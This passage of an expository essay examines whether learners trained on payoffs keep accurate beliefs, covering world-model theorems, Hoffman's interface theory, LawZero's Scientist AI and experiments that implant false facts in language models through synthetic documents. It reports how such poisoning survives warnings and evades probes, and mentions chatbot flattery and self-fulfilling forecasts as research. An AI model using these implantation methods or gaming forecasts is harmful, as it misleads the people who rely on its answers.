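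To issue the certificate, one already needs a good estimate of the true probability, from a simulator or from logged data, so the procedure can check what an agent has learned but cannot replace finding out the probability oneself. Lu and colleagues also show that a check is necessary, because when an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as good. Someone who saw only the behaviour and assumed that the agent was competent might conclude that this false model was correct.

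In a maze with 625 states, the agent fetched a key and opened a door by a nearly optimal route when both were on transitions that had passed the check. When a pen and paper were on transitions that had failed it, the agent often got stuck in loops. This agent also planned from an explicit model, so the test shows that the certificate can be used to find the reliable parts of a model already known to exist.

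An agent with a single goal may need to know very little. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an agent that maximises one reward, sees the current state and has no memory. If we start with no idea how an environment with N states and m actions works, learning which policy is optimal gives us exactly N log₂ m bits of information about it. This is because a policy picks one of m actions in each state, and all mᴺ policies are equally likely to be optimal. The amount is the same for any reward that is not the same in every state.

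In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, that comes to 46 bits, while a full description would take 1,900 independent probabilities. Similarly, the paperclip agent with one truck has to know which warehouse is more likely to hold the wire, but not whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9, because the truck should go to the same warehouse either way.

The theorems thus require accuracy only about what an agent's goals depend on. If nothing the robot might have to do depends on the colour of the warehouse roof, it can be wrong about the colour, or have no belief about it, and still do its tasks just as well. The dispute over whether evolution favours true beliefs is partly about how wide a range of goals natural selection has tested.

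### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues prove that their theorem cannot extend to agents whose goals concern only the next step. Suppose one button lights a lamp with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2. A robot whose goal is to have the lamp lit at the next step should press the first, but it should do the same if the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.02. It only has to rank the buttons correctly, not estimate how often either works. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. Perfect success at one-step goals therefore puts no limit on how wrong an estimate of any single transition probability could be.

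This exemption depends on the kind of choice as well as the short horizon. Nayebi shows that simple bets for or against an event have the same weakness, since an agent should bet on an event whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.9. The agent can instead choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. An agent that gives the event a probability of 0.7 will prefer the event to a lottery with a 65% chance of winning, but not to one with a 75% chance. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average failure rate of δ, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). For a perfect agent and ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05.

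Text prediction also involves only the next token, but the exemption doesn't apply to it in the same way, because a good logarithmic score requires accurate probabilities for the possible next tokens, not just the correct ranking.

### Environments that the agent only partly observes

In most real environments, an agent sees only part of what matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to this case, and to agents that act partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. Surprisingly, the result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent.

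The theorem implies that if the agent succeeds, its choices reflect the true probabilities, but it does not imply that the agent could succeed. In the gate example, a blind robot could press the right button and then wander at random, since it would eventually come to the gate and push it as often as necessary. Only its choice of button would reflect knowledge. Cifuentes notes that such a robot could achieve the goal without ever knowing that it had. The argument also gives the robot unlimited time, and a penalty for slowness might make the result false.

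The extension works because the goals refer to the real state of the world. If they referred only to what the agent will observe, a blind agent could achieve them perfectly while knowing nothing about the world behind its observations. Nayebi works out what success at predicting observations requires. Suppose two corridors look identical, and a lamp is about to light with probability 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other. An agent that has forgotten which corridor it entered will bet the same way in both. In one of them it will win only a quarter as often as it could, an average shortfall of 37.5% if it visits the two equally often. An agent with a smaller average shortfall must remember which corridor it entered.

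But if two hidden worlds always produce the same observations, a learner whose success depends only on its observations can succeed while believing in the wrong one. The same gap between observations and the world lets an agent succeed by using a delusion box, which allows it to rewrite its own observations.

The argument also implies that if nobody can learn how an environment behaves, no training method can produce an agent that reliably achieves long goals there. The theorems assume a successful agent and do not show which training objectives would produce one.

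### Whether a recoverable model is a belief

Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it or knows what it encodes. The policy could be a huge table that lists the right action for every goal and history. Someone could work out the gate's probability of 0.7 from the table, although no entry in it stands for the gate.

The theorem supports Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy standard but not their use standard, which requires that altering some internal representation of the gate would change what the agent does. Still, the table is not a realistic alternative. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, and exponentially even if each goal offers only two alternatives. A learner of limited size that handles most of these goals has to compute its choices from something more compact,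 most obviously a model of the environment. This makes it likely, but does not prove, that a very general agent has beliefs in the stronger sense.

The procedure can also recover false beliefs. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, its choices in response to the same questions reveal that model with the same error bound, even if the agent fails in the world. The guarantee that the agent's beliefs are accurate comes from its success in the real environment.

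This also avoids Taylor's problem that a false belief and an odd preference can produce the same behaviour, but only if we assume that the agent pursues the goals we give it. A robot with a goal of its own might press the green button for reasons unrelated to the gate, just as it might give a false answer if we asked it for the probability.

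## The view that learning for reward favours useful beliefs over true ones

The world-model theorems allow an agent to be wrong about anything its goals do not test. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his collaborators go further and argue that natural selection eliminates senses tuned to truth in favour of senses tuned to payoffs. Hoffman's interface theory of perception compares what we see to icons on a computer desktop. An icon helps someone edit a file, although its colour, shape and position resemble nothing inside the computer. On this theory, physical objects and even space and time are icons. Fitness, like reward, contains no term for truth, so if the argument works for animals, it should also apply to other learners trained on payoffs.

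### Simulations in which accurate perception dies out

In *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) classify perceptual strategies by how much of the world's structure they preserve. A naive realist strategy copies the world exactly. A critical realist strategy may leave a lot out, but the relations among its percepts match relations in the world; for example, green might always mean more food than red. An interface strategy need not match the world in any way.

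In their simplest game, two animals take turns to choose one of three territories, each with a random amount of food from 1 to 100. An animal with the "truth" strategy sees the exact amounts. An animal with the "simple" strategy sees green if a territory has more food than some threshold and red otherwise, and picks a green one at random if there is one. Because seeing more takes more time, the simple animal chooses first when it meets a truth animal. The best threshold for the simple strategy is 100/√3, or about 58, which gives the following average payoffs.

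| | Against simple | Against truth |
|---|---|---|
| Simple earns | 59 | 70 |
| Truth earns | 55 | 63 |

The simple strategy earns more against either opponent, so it takes over the population, even before Mark and colleagues deduct the extra energy that the truth strategy needs. This result depends on who chooses first, since an animal with perfect sight that chose first would average 75.5, compared with 70 for simple. The benefit of detailed information in this game doesn't justify the energy it takes, but simple's percepts are still in the right order. The game shows that coarse perception can beat exact perception, which few people would dispute.

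### A payoff that peaks in the middle

Hoffman's more surprising results involve payoffs that rise and then fall. An animal can die from too little water or from too much, and the same holds for salt, oxygen and blood sugar. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, use the example of a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty pools. Suppose there are eleven equally common levels of salinity, and their payoffs for egg-laying, from freshest to saltiest, are

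0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2, 0.

The frog has only two percepts, red and green. It must choose between two random pools, and it picks the one whose colour has the higher average payoff, or either pool if both look the same.

| Levels seen as green | Average payoff of green pools | Average payoff of red pools | What the frog earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 11 | 9.2 | 11.0 | 10.6 |
| 4 to 11 | 12.5 | 4.0 | 11.9 |
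| 4 to 8 | 17.6 | 4.0 | 13.6 |

A frog that chose without looking would earn 10.2, and the even split in the top row earns barely more. The middle row shows the highest payoff possible with two percepts that preserve the order of salinity. The bottom row earns more by giving up that order and using red for both the freshest and the saltiest pools. When Berke and colleagues let populations evolve with a single peaked payoff, 92% of their simulations ended with a code that did not preserve order.

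If we take green to mean "between 4 and 8", a frog that sees green is never wrong, even though Hoffman would call the code in the bottom row non-veridical. The frog cannot distinguish very fresh water from very salty water, but it can lack that knowledge without believing anything false. This difference between missing a distinction and having a false belief affects how much Hoffman's other results can show.

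### What the Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem compares

In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues compare two ways an animal could use the same senses. They assume the animal knows the payoff of each state of the world and how common each state is. A sensory state usually leaves several world states possible, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each.

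- The "Truth" strategy finds the most probable world state for each territory, looks up its payoff, and picks the territory where this payoff is highest.
- The "Fitness-only" strategy averages the payoffs of all the possible world states, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the territory with the highest average.

Suppose each of two territories has three possible states, one with probability 0.4 and two with probability 0.3 each. In territory A, the most probable state has a payoff of 10 and the others have a payoff of 0. In territory B, the most probable state has a payoff of 6 and the others have a payoff of 8. Truth picks A and gets an average payoff of 4, while Fitness-only picks B and gets an average of 7.2.

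Fitness-only never has a lower expected payoff, because it always picks the option with the highest. The theorem also quantifies how strongly Fitness-only dominates, and according to the version published in 2021, this dominance grows with the number of available percepts. In an evolutionary game, payoffs determine how many offspring a strategy leaves, so Fitness-only spreads through the population.

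However, both strategies use the same probabilities for the same world states. If those probabilities were badly wrong, Fitness-only would also choose badly. The theorem shows that acting on all of one's probabilities is better than acting as if the most likely possibility were certain. A calibrated learner that maximises expected payoff already follows the Fitness-only strategy, so the theorem is no reason for it to prefer less accurate beliefs.

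Hoffman's side can answer that the theorem is conditional. It assumes, as vision science commonly does, that perception infers states of the world, and shows that the usual way of doing so loses. An animal might also make the same choices using an inherited shortcut that involves no probabilities. But whether a shortcut is good enough depends on the task. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024), a study of bees and bats, argues that even an animal that only maximises fitness needs an internal model of its surroundings that is geometrically consistent with real space.

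### How often payoffs preserve the order of the world

A companion result drops all assumptions about how the animal perceives or decides. Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020), in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, ask how many payoff functions preserve the structure of the world. For amounts of a resource, the structure is their order, and a payoff function preserves it if payoffs never fall as the amount rises, or never rise. With n amounts and m possible payoffs, the number of such functions is

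2 × C(n + m − 2, m − 1) out of mⁿ − (m − 1)ⁿ,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The count includes only functions that reach the highest payoff somewhere. For eleven amounts and eleven payoffs, about 370,000 functions out of 185 billion preserve order, or one in 500,000. The fraction goes to zero as the numbers grow, and the same happens for three other structures, which concern rearrangements, rotations and probabilities. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* concludes that natural selection almost surely makes our perceptions of these structures non-veridical.

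This conclusion depends on treating all payoff functions as equally likely, and most of them vary at random from one amount to the next. The authors defend equal weights as the only unbiased choice and doubt that anyone could justify another. Berke and colleagues argue for a different choice. If similar salinities had unrelated payoffs, a frog would gain nothing by sensing salinity, so senses for a quantity should evolve mainly where similar amounts have similar payoffs. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor has also called it unwarranted to assume that payoffs have little to do with the world's structure.

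We can therefore infer little from the count about the payoffs that real senses serve. Hoffman's point that many of those payoffs peak in the middle still stands. A critic might reply that a peaked function nearly preserves order, so perception should be nearly veridical. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* answers that such a function also nearly preserves countless structures that the world does not have.

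The argument also seems to undermine itself, since it relies on the theory of evolution, which is based on observations of organisms and DNA. Its proponents reply that they need only an abstract process of variation, selection and retention. This protects the theorems, but not the claim that real payoffs usually peak in the middle. The evidence for that claim includes measured limits on the oxygen levels humans can survive, which we know only through perception, including our reading of instruments.

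### One set of senses, several needs

*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* points out that eucalyptus leaves feed a hungry koala, poison a hungry human and are useless to a koala looking for a mate. Payoffs thus depend on the organism, its condition and what it is trying to do. The theorems hold all three fixed, but a koala has to use the same eyes when it is hungry and when it is looking for a mate. In 2012 Hoffman and Manish Singh considered whether perception would be more truthful if it had to serve more payoff functions. They saw no reason why it should, but left the question open pending detailed models.

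The psychologist Barton Anderson objected in 2015 that animals often have to correct an imbalance. Suppose the frog's body can have too much or too little salt, which the frog can correct by drinking fresh water or eating something salty. If a low level and a high level feel the same, the frog can tell that something is wrong but not whether to drink or eat. When both problems are equally common, it will make things worse half the time. It needs a percept that rises steadily with the amount of salt, together with a preference for the middle. A peaked payoff is therefore a reason for the preference to peak, but not for the percept to peak. As Dalla Riva notes in *Between Interface and Truth* (2026), Anderson gave no formal model of this argument.

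Martínez, in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019), models a related problem using bark beetles, which choose trees by both smell and bark colour. One part of the beetle converts the strength of a smell, a number between 0 and 1, into one of four signals. Another part reads the signals from three trees and picks one. When the payoff always peaks at a smell strength of 0.5, the best order-preserving code earns 0.48 and the best interface code earns 0.67, as Hoffman would expect. Martínez then makes the best smell depend on the bark, with a peak at 0.2 for dark trees and 0.8 for light ones. The beetle picks the lowest signal when the bark is dark and the highest when it is light. The order-preserving code now earns 0.66, while the best interface code earns 0.44. The interface code does better again only when the two peaks are less than about 0.15 apart, which makes the two contexts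 nearly the same task.

This comparison somewhat understates the value of the interface codes, because the beetle reads them the same way whatever the bark colour. A beetle that adjusted its reading to the bark could use some of them well. Smells of 0 and 0.4, for example, are equally far from the dark-bark peak and nearly worthless on light bark, so a code could merge them with little loss of payoff on either bark, although this would break the order of the smells. The beetle has to preserve the distinctions that affect its payoffs, and order is only an approximate guide to those.

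Berke and colleagues ran a more general test. As with the frog, the resource had eleven levels and the agents had two colours to represent them. Each agent had to use the same colour code for every task, but it knew which task it faced and could prefer red for one and green for another. Each simulation started with 1,000 random codes and ran for 1,500 generations. A few order-preserving codes won even with a single task, which Berke and colleagues explain by the shape of the payoff functions. Every function rose and then fell, but some peaked near one end of the scale, so the best code for that task alone happened to preserve order.

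| Number of possible tasks | Simulations in which an order-preserving code became the most common |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

Many of the random tasks were similar to one another. When Berke and colleagues used only two tasks, whose payoff functions overlapped by about a tenth, an order-preserving code won every time. With an overlap of about half, it won 91% of the time.

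For example, suppose the frog also eats fly larvae, whose value falls evenly from 10 in the freshest pools to 0 in the saltiest. Under the code that was best for eggs, red and green pools are both worth 5 on average, so colour doesn't help the frog find food.

These simulations depend on the assumption that perception cannot readjust to each goal. Berke and colleagues cite visual illusions as support, since people may still see one line as longer than another after measuring both and finding them equal. They acknowledge that the assumption is controversial, and that an animal with more perceptual dimensions than tasks could devote a separate interface to each task. Their standard for veridicality is also modest. Most of the agents that evolved with 2,000 tasks divided the eleven levels into two nearly equal halves, so they could not distinguish level 6 from level 11 if both fell in the same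 half. Because the agents had only two percepts, every possible way of dividing the levels was coarse, and the tasks determined which division did the least harm.

### Which distinctions selection keeps

Dalla Riva drops the requirement to preserve order and instead specifies exactly which distinctions matter. The framework applies to any fixed representation of the world that has to serve several tasks, whether natural selection or neural network training produced it.

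The world has finitely many states, and state w has probability π(w). A fixed encoding maps each state to a percept. States with the same percept form a cell C, with total probability π(C). A task f assigns each state a number that the agent has to estimate, such as the value of a pool for laying eggs. Tasks come from a distribution μ, which gives more weight to tasks that are more frequent or have higher stakes. The agent knows the current task and can interpret the same percept differently for different tasks.

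If the penalty is the squared error, the agent's best estimate is the average value of f over the states in the cell it perceives. The remaining error is the variance of f within that cell, which equals half the average squared difference between two states drawn at random from it. Averaging over tasks therefore gives an expected error R that depends only on which pairs of states the encoding merges:

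R = Σ over cells C of [1/π(C)] × Σ over pairs {v, w} in C of π(v)π(w)σ²(v, w),

where σ²(v, w) is the average of (f(v) − f(w))² over the tasks in μ. The tasks *separate* two states if σ²(v, w) is above zero, which means that the states have different values on some tasks that actually occur.

If a frog's only task is laying eggs, salinity levels 3 and 9 are both worth 10, so σ² is 0 and merging them does not increase the frog's expected error. If half of its tasks are finding larvae to eat, for which the two levels are worth 8 and 2, σ² becomes ½ × 0 + ½ × 36 = 18 and merging them does increase the error.

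The central theorem follows because every term in the formula is zero or positive. The expected error is therefore zero exactly when the encoding merges only states that the tasks do not separate. This is possible if and only if there are at least as many percepts as groups of states that need separating. The egg-laying frog needs six percepts, because its eleven levels have only six different payoffs, but a frog that also looks for larvae needs eleven. Adding a task can increase the number of percepts needed but never reduce it.

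If there are too few percepts, the best encoding minimises R. It keeps the distinctions that matter in common or high-stakes tasks and merges the rest. Dalla Riva gives the example of a bird of prey that detects movement in fine detail but hardly notices the texture of stationary objects.

The theorem for a fixed set of tasks is slightly weaker than Dalla Riva's summary of it, which is that selection preserves exactly the distinctions the tasks require. An encoding with unnecessary distinctions has the same error as one without them, so selection favours neither unless the extra distinctions carry a penalty. Dalla Riva also proves that an evolving population converges on the best encoding that mutations can reach, which may not be the best overall.

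The single-task case also supports Hoffman less than it may seem to. If every state has a different value in a task, the agent must tell all the states apart to estimate those values exactly. For a single task, an interface that merges distant states is optimal only if those states have the same value or the agent has too few percepts to give each state its own.

The theorem shows that an optimised agent with enough percepts can distinguish all the states that its tasks separate. For a learner whose beliefs show in its predictions and choices, this ability matters more than whether its internal states resemble anything. The theorem does not show that percepts resemble the world. Renaming or reordering the percepts leaves R unchanged, because the agent can adjust how it reads them. Hoffman could therefore accept the result and still maintain that space and time are icons.

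### Four states and two questions

*When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) covers all 15 ways of grouping four equally likely states, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. An agent may be asked for the first bit or the second. If both questions are equally common and the agent can choose a suitable answer rule for each, the best accuracy for some of the groupings is as follows.

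| Grouping | First bit | Second bit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| {00, 01}, {10, 11} | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| {00, 01, 10}, {11} | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| {00, 10}, {01}, {11} | 75% | 100% | 87.5% |
| {00}, {01}, {10}, {11} | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two categories are enough to answer the first question perfectly. The grouping {00, 10}, {01}, {11} carries more information about the world (1.5 bits rather than 1), but gets only 75% on that question because it merges two states whose first bits differ. An agent can therefore do better with less information if that information is more relevant to the question. But discarding distinctions from a given grouping never helps. In 135 comparisons between a grouping and a finer version of it, the finer one was better in 90 and equally good in 45.

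Dalla Riva's formula leads to the same conclusion about the first grouping. The states 00 and 01 differ only in the second bit, and half of the tasks are about that bit, so σ² is ½. Each state has probability ¼ and each cell has probability ½, so each cell contributes (¼ × ¼ × ½)/½ = 1/16 and the total is 1/8. If no task is about the second bit, σ² is 0 and so is the error. With four categories, the error is zero whatever the task.

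The agent in the bottom row scores 100% only if it knows which question has been asked. An agent with one fixed response to each state is right about both bits in 00 if it responds with 0, and in 11 if it responds with 1. But in 01 and 10 the two questions have opposite answers, so it is right about only one of them. Its average is 75%, the same as for an agent with two categories. The distinctions an agent perceives are useful only if it can respond to them flexibly, and all the replies to Hoffman rely on this.

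The best number of categories also depends on how much each extra one reduces the reward. If a correct answer is worth 1 and each extra category reduces the reward by more than 0.125, two categories are better than four even when both questions arise. If only the first question arises, any reduction makes two categories better, and selection then favours removing unnecessary distinctions.

### When a false belief pays directly

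None of these examples involves an agent that gains from being wrong about something it could have got right, but philosophers have proposed such cases. A discussion on the blog Leiter Reports (2019) mentions Christopher Peacocke's example of a prey animal that sees a predator 30 feet away as if it were 20 feet away, and survives because it flees sooner. It also mentions Adrienne Prettyman's work on real inaccuracies in human spatial vision that help people tell things apart.

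Peacocke's animal benefits from underestimating distance only if it cannot change its response. If it always flees from predators that seem to be 20 feet away, underestimating the distance may save its life. But an animal that sees distances correctly and flees at 30 feet would be just as safe, and could use the same perception to judge a jump. An animal that can adjust its response does not need a false belief to be cautious, though the perception may be easier for evolution to alter than the response.

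Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz (2014), in *Evolving useful delusions*, simulate agents whose false beliefs sustain cooperation. Each agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with three neighbours. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. In a friendly environment, an agent that defects against a cooperator earns 1.3, while the cooperator loses 0.3. In a competitive environment, the defector earns 1.9 and the cooperator loses 0.9. The real payoffs determine which agents reproduce, but the agents never see them. Each agent inherits a belief about the payoffs from its parent, with occasional small mutations, and learns from experience how often others cooperate. It then chooses the action that seems to have the highest payoff.

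In the friendly environment, most agents evolved to believe that they were playing a game in which cooperation was the only rational choice, and none had a correct picture of the dilemma. They cooperated much more than agents in the competitive environment, where most evolved roughly correct beliefs. An agent surrounded by cooperators could raise its earnings from 1 to 1.3 per game by defecting. But offspring fill nearby places, so its descendants would soon play one another and earn nothing. Accurate perception uses no extra resources in this model. The false belief is advantageous because it changes behaviour in a way that benefits a whole neighbourhood.

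Selection favours the false belief partly because the simulated agents always maximise the payoff they believe in, so only a change in belief can make them cooperate. An agent that knew the true payoffs but cared about its neighbours could behave in the same way. Kaznatcheev and colleagues allow that the inherited "beliefs" may represent emotional biases, such as a dislike of inequality. The simulation therefore shows that selection can favour acting as if the payoffs were different, but it does not show whether the cause is a delusion or a preference.

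### Telling useful distortion from coarseness

The direction of the errors helps tell the two apart. A frog that sees only "between 4 and 8" should estimate the salinity as 6, and its errors will cancel out over many pools. Peacocke's animal errs in the same direction every time. A calibration test could reveal this, provided it measured the animal's estimate of distance separately from its willingness to flee.

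New tasks would give further evidence of whether an animal's perception has lost information or only distorted it. An animal that sees every distance as two-thirds of its real size has lost no information, so it could learn to compensate if a new task required this. A frog to which two different pools look the same cannot learn to tell them apart, however much it practises. An experimenter could therefore hold perception fixed, reward the animal for responding to the difference, and see whether its performance improved. The same test works on a neural network if the experimenter freezes its internal representation and trains only the part that produces answers.

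Neither test shows that an error exists because it is useful. To show that, an experimenter would have to change the payoffs while keeping the evidence the same. If being caught by a predator became more harmful, an accurate animal would flee sooner, but its estimate of the predator's distance would stay the same. A useful distortion in that estimate should instead grow, over generations if it is inherited. Kaznatcheev and colleagues propose a comparison of this kind for people. Their model predicts that we misrepresent social situations more in friendly settings than in competitive ones. To rule out kindness as the explanation, the experimenter could pay participants to predict what two strangers would earn in the same game.

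Such experiments also have to separate what people perceive from what they report. One well-known study reported that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks, which would be a useful distortion if it discouraged tiring climbs. Berke and colleagues describe a later experiment that gave participants another explanation for the backpack. The effect vanished, which suggests that the backpack had changed people's answers but not how steep the hill looked.

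## The view that a learner should be trained on accuracy alone

A learner can develop useful delusions when its reward depends on what its beliefs make it do. One response is to remove such rewards from training and score the learner only on how well it explains a fixed body of data. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, wants to build a powerful AI system on this principle. Its scientific director, Yoshua Bengio, told 80,000 Hours that developers could make AI honest by changing only the training objective and how they process the data.

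Bengio's group proposed this system, the Scientist AI, in 2025. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains it without mathematics, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal account. The formal paper reports no experiments, so the case for the design rests on theoretical arguments and experiments with other models.

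### An estimator and a generator

The Scientist AI has two main components. The estimator takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that it is true. The generator suggests hypotheses and explanations for the estimator to assess. (The formal paper calls them the Predictor and the Explainer.)

Suppose the question is whether it will rain tomorrow, and the generator produces the hypothesis that a cold front will arrive. The estimator gives the front a probability of 0.4, and gives rain a probability of 0.8 if the front arrives and 0.1 if it doesn't. The combined probability of rain is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38.

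If the estimator's probabilities were perfectly consistent, the answer would be 0.38 whatever the generator produced. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore think that only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may produce misleading arguments, but the estimator determines how much they count. A real estimator will not be perfectly consistent, though, so a generator could still shift the answer by producing only the points on which the estimator errs in one direction.

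The estimator's target is a Bayesian posterior. Every possible causal model of the world starts with a probability, with shorter models favoured, and that probability then rises or falls according to how well the model explains the data. If two models explain the data equally well, the estimator averages over them. Bengio and colleagues call an estimator honest if its answers depend only on the starting probabilities, the available models and the data, and not on the effects the answers would have. This definition concerns how an answer is produced rather than whether a report matches a belief.

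### Why prediction might not need preferences

Fornasiere and colleagues compare the estimator to the laws of physics, which predict where an apple will fall without favouring any outcome for the person underneath. They describe agency as having three parts: intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others). The Scientist AI should be very intelligent but have little of the other two.

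In their view, a classifier trained with the logarithmic score has no preferences, but one that gives double weight to one class does. The Brier score shows why this matters. If the designer doubles the penalty on rainy days only, a forecaster who believes that rain has probability 0.7 and reports r minimises

2 × 0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r²,

and her best report rises from 0.7 to 0.82. If the designer doubles the penalty on all days, her best report is still 0.7.

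The design's central rule, *consequence invariance*, is that no training signal may depend on the consequences of a prediction. This excludes rewarding answers because people like them, a practice that LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* blames for flattery in current chatbots. It also stops developers from choosing between versions of the estimator by how well each version's forecasts turned out after release. The estimator may still learn to predict consequences, including those of its own answers, but it is not rewarded for bringing them about.

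### From what people write to what is true

Fornasiere and colleagues point out that people often write to persuade or entertain, and many of their assertions are false. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, a model trained to predict that text would repeat them, just as Krestnikov's small models failed to filter out consistent errors.

LawZero's remedy is to attribute each claim to its source. "The Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth is flat" can be true even though the Earth is not flat. A program would convert the training data into such records, giving each claim's source, place of publication and date. It would state a claim as fact only if the claim were a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven result.

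With attribution alone, the model would learn only who said what. The design therefore also requires the generator to include "x is true" among the possible explanations whenever a record contains someone's claim that x. The estimator must then assign x a probability, which training adjusts according to how well x helps explain the records.

Suppose three websites make the same claim, each site is right 80% of the time, and the claim had a probability of 0.5 beforehand. If the sites made their judgements independently, the probability that the claim is true is

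0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) ≈ 0.98.

If two of the three sources copied the third, the probability that the claim is true is only 0.8, and a thousand more copies would not change it. But a text predictor can improve its predictions by making the sentence more probable with every copy.

This calculation requires an estimate of how reliable the sites are, which the estimator cannot get from their agreement alone. Three sites that are right 80% of the time would agree on a true claim as often as three sites that are wrong 80% of the time would agree on a false one. Measurements and proofs can settle some claims, and the results show which sources to trust. On subjects where claims can almost never be settled, the estimator has to generalise from other subjects.

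Bengio and colleagues expect this to work because a single fact about the world can be a shorter explanation of what many people say than a separate account of each person. But "most educated people believe x" might explain the same statements about as well as "x is true". They assume that the estimator will learn the intended meaning, an assumption that experiments should test.

### What happens when models learn from false documents

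The closest evidence comes from experiments that implant false beliefs in ordinary language models. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* with synthetic document fine-tuning. For each of 24 false facts, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took the fact for granted. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and continued training Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture, implanting one fact at a time.

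One implanted fact was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To find out whether the model had only memorised the sentence, researchers asked it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Implanted facts generally carried over to tasks like these. Although the training documents were all in English, they also affected answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

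Most of the false beliefs persisted after a warning that the model had just learned something false, and after a four-turn debate in which another model pointed out contradictions. Longer reasoning made little difference in tests on a reasoning model, which switched between the false claim and the true one partway through in at most 10% of cases. A model given a persuasive instruction in the prompt instead of fine-tuning answered similarly on ordinary tasks but often gave up the falsehood under pressure, so fine-tuning had evidently changed more than what the model was willing to say.

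How deeply the model believed a falsehood depended on how plausible it was. In a separate test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes to tell the false ones from true statements.

| Kind of falsehood | Example | Belief under pressure | Escaped the probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | mostly held | all |
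| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | mostly held | 3 of 5 |
| Technical detail | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | mostly held | none |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | often gave way | none |

Detection does not prove disbelief, because the probes may have picked up on quirks of the synthetic documents, such as how often they called something surprising.

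The results on sources are more worrying for LawZero. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all, and this made no difference to what the model believed. They also added a notice to every document stating that someone had "inserted [it] into LLM training data to make them believe something false". The notice weakened the model's belief only in the obvious falsehoods. The model could recognise that the documents were false when asked directly, but it apparently didn't use this ability while learning from them.

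In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found the same effect with documents that flag a claim as false. According to a press report, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the belief persisted when the documents repeated the warning many times, or presented the claim as fiction or as coming from a debunked conspiracy website. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres gold. A model trained on the flagged documents predicted that he would easily beat a user who runs the distance in 12 seconds. Adding the correct fact, in this case that Noah Lyles won, reduced belief more, but the average belief rate across six claims was still 39.9%.

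Some kinds of context do reduce a model's belief in falsehoods it is trained on. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations with an instruction to pretend that a falsehood was true, and the model did not believe the falsehood once they removed the instruction. In an informal experiment, the forum user gabeorosan found that naming a known fiction author, or quoting an expert who rejected the claim, reduced belief more than a plain statement that the document was false. Models may respond better to signs of unreliability that resemble those in their original training data.

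These experiments show that labelling sources is not enough if the objective is still to predict text. A model that has read the warning still gets a lower loss by predicting the false sentences that follow it, because the loss doesn't depend on whether they are true. The Scientist AI would have to give "x is true" its own probability, so it might learn differently from the same records, but any benefit would have to come from that explicit inference rather than from attribution alone.

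A later experiment suggests that models can learn what a label means if they see enough examples. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, placing each document's fact in a special tag before it. They then put new false facts in the tag and measured how often the model acted on them without mentioning the tag or the prompt. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The beliefs were still easier to dislodge than those from training on a single fact.

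LawZero similarly needs its estimator to learn that one format means "this is true" and another means "someone said this". Sutradhar and Roger's results make that seem feasible. But their model came to treat false statements as true, which shows that the format does not guarantee accuracy. Bengio and colleagues propose testing the estimator with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a claim or about its truth, and checking that its answers stay the same when the questions are paraphrased or translated.

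### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even with perfect data, rewarding accuracy can go wrong when people act on forecasts. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who wants to predict his team's result at the World Cup. He could make his prediction more likely to be right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. A system that can influence events only through its forecasts can have a similar incentive to make self-fulfilling ones.

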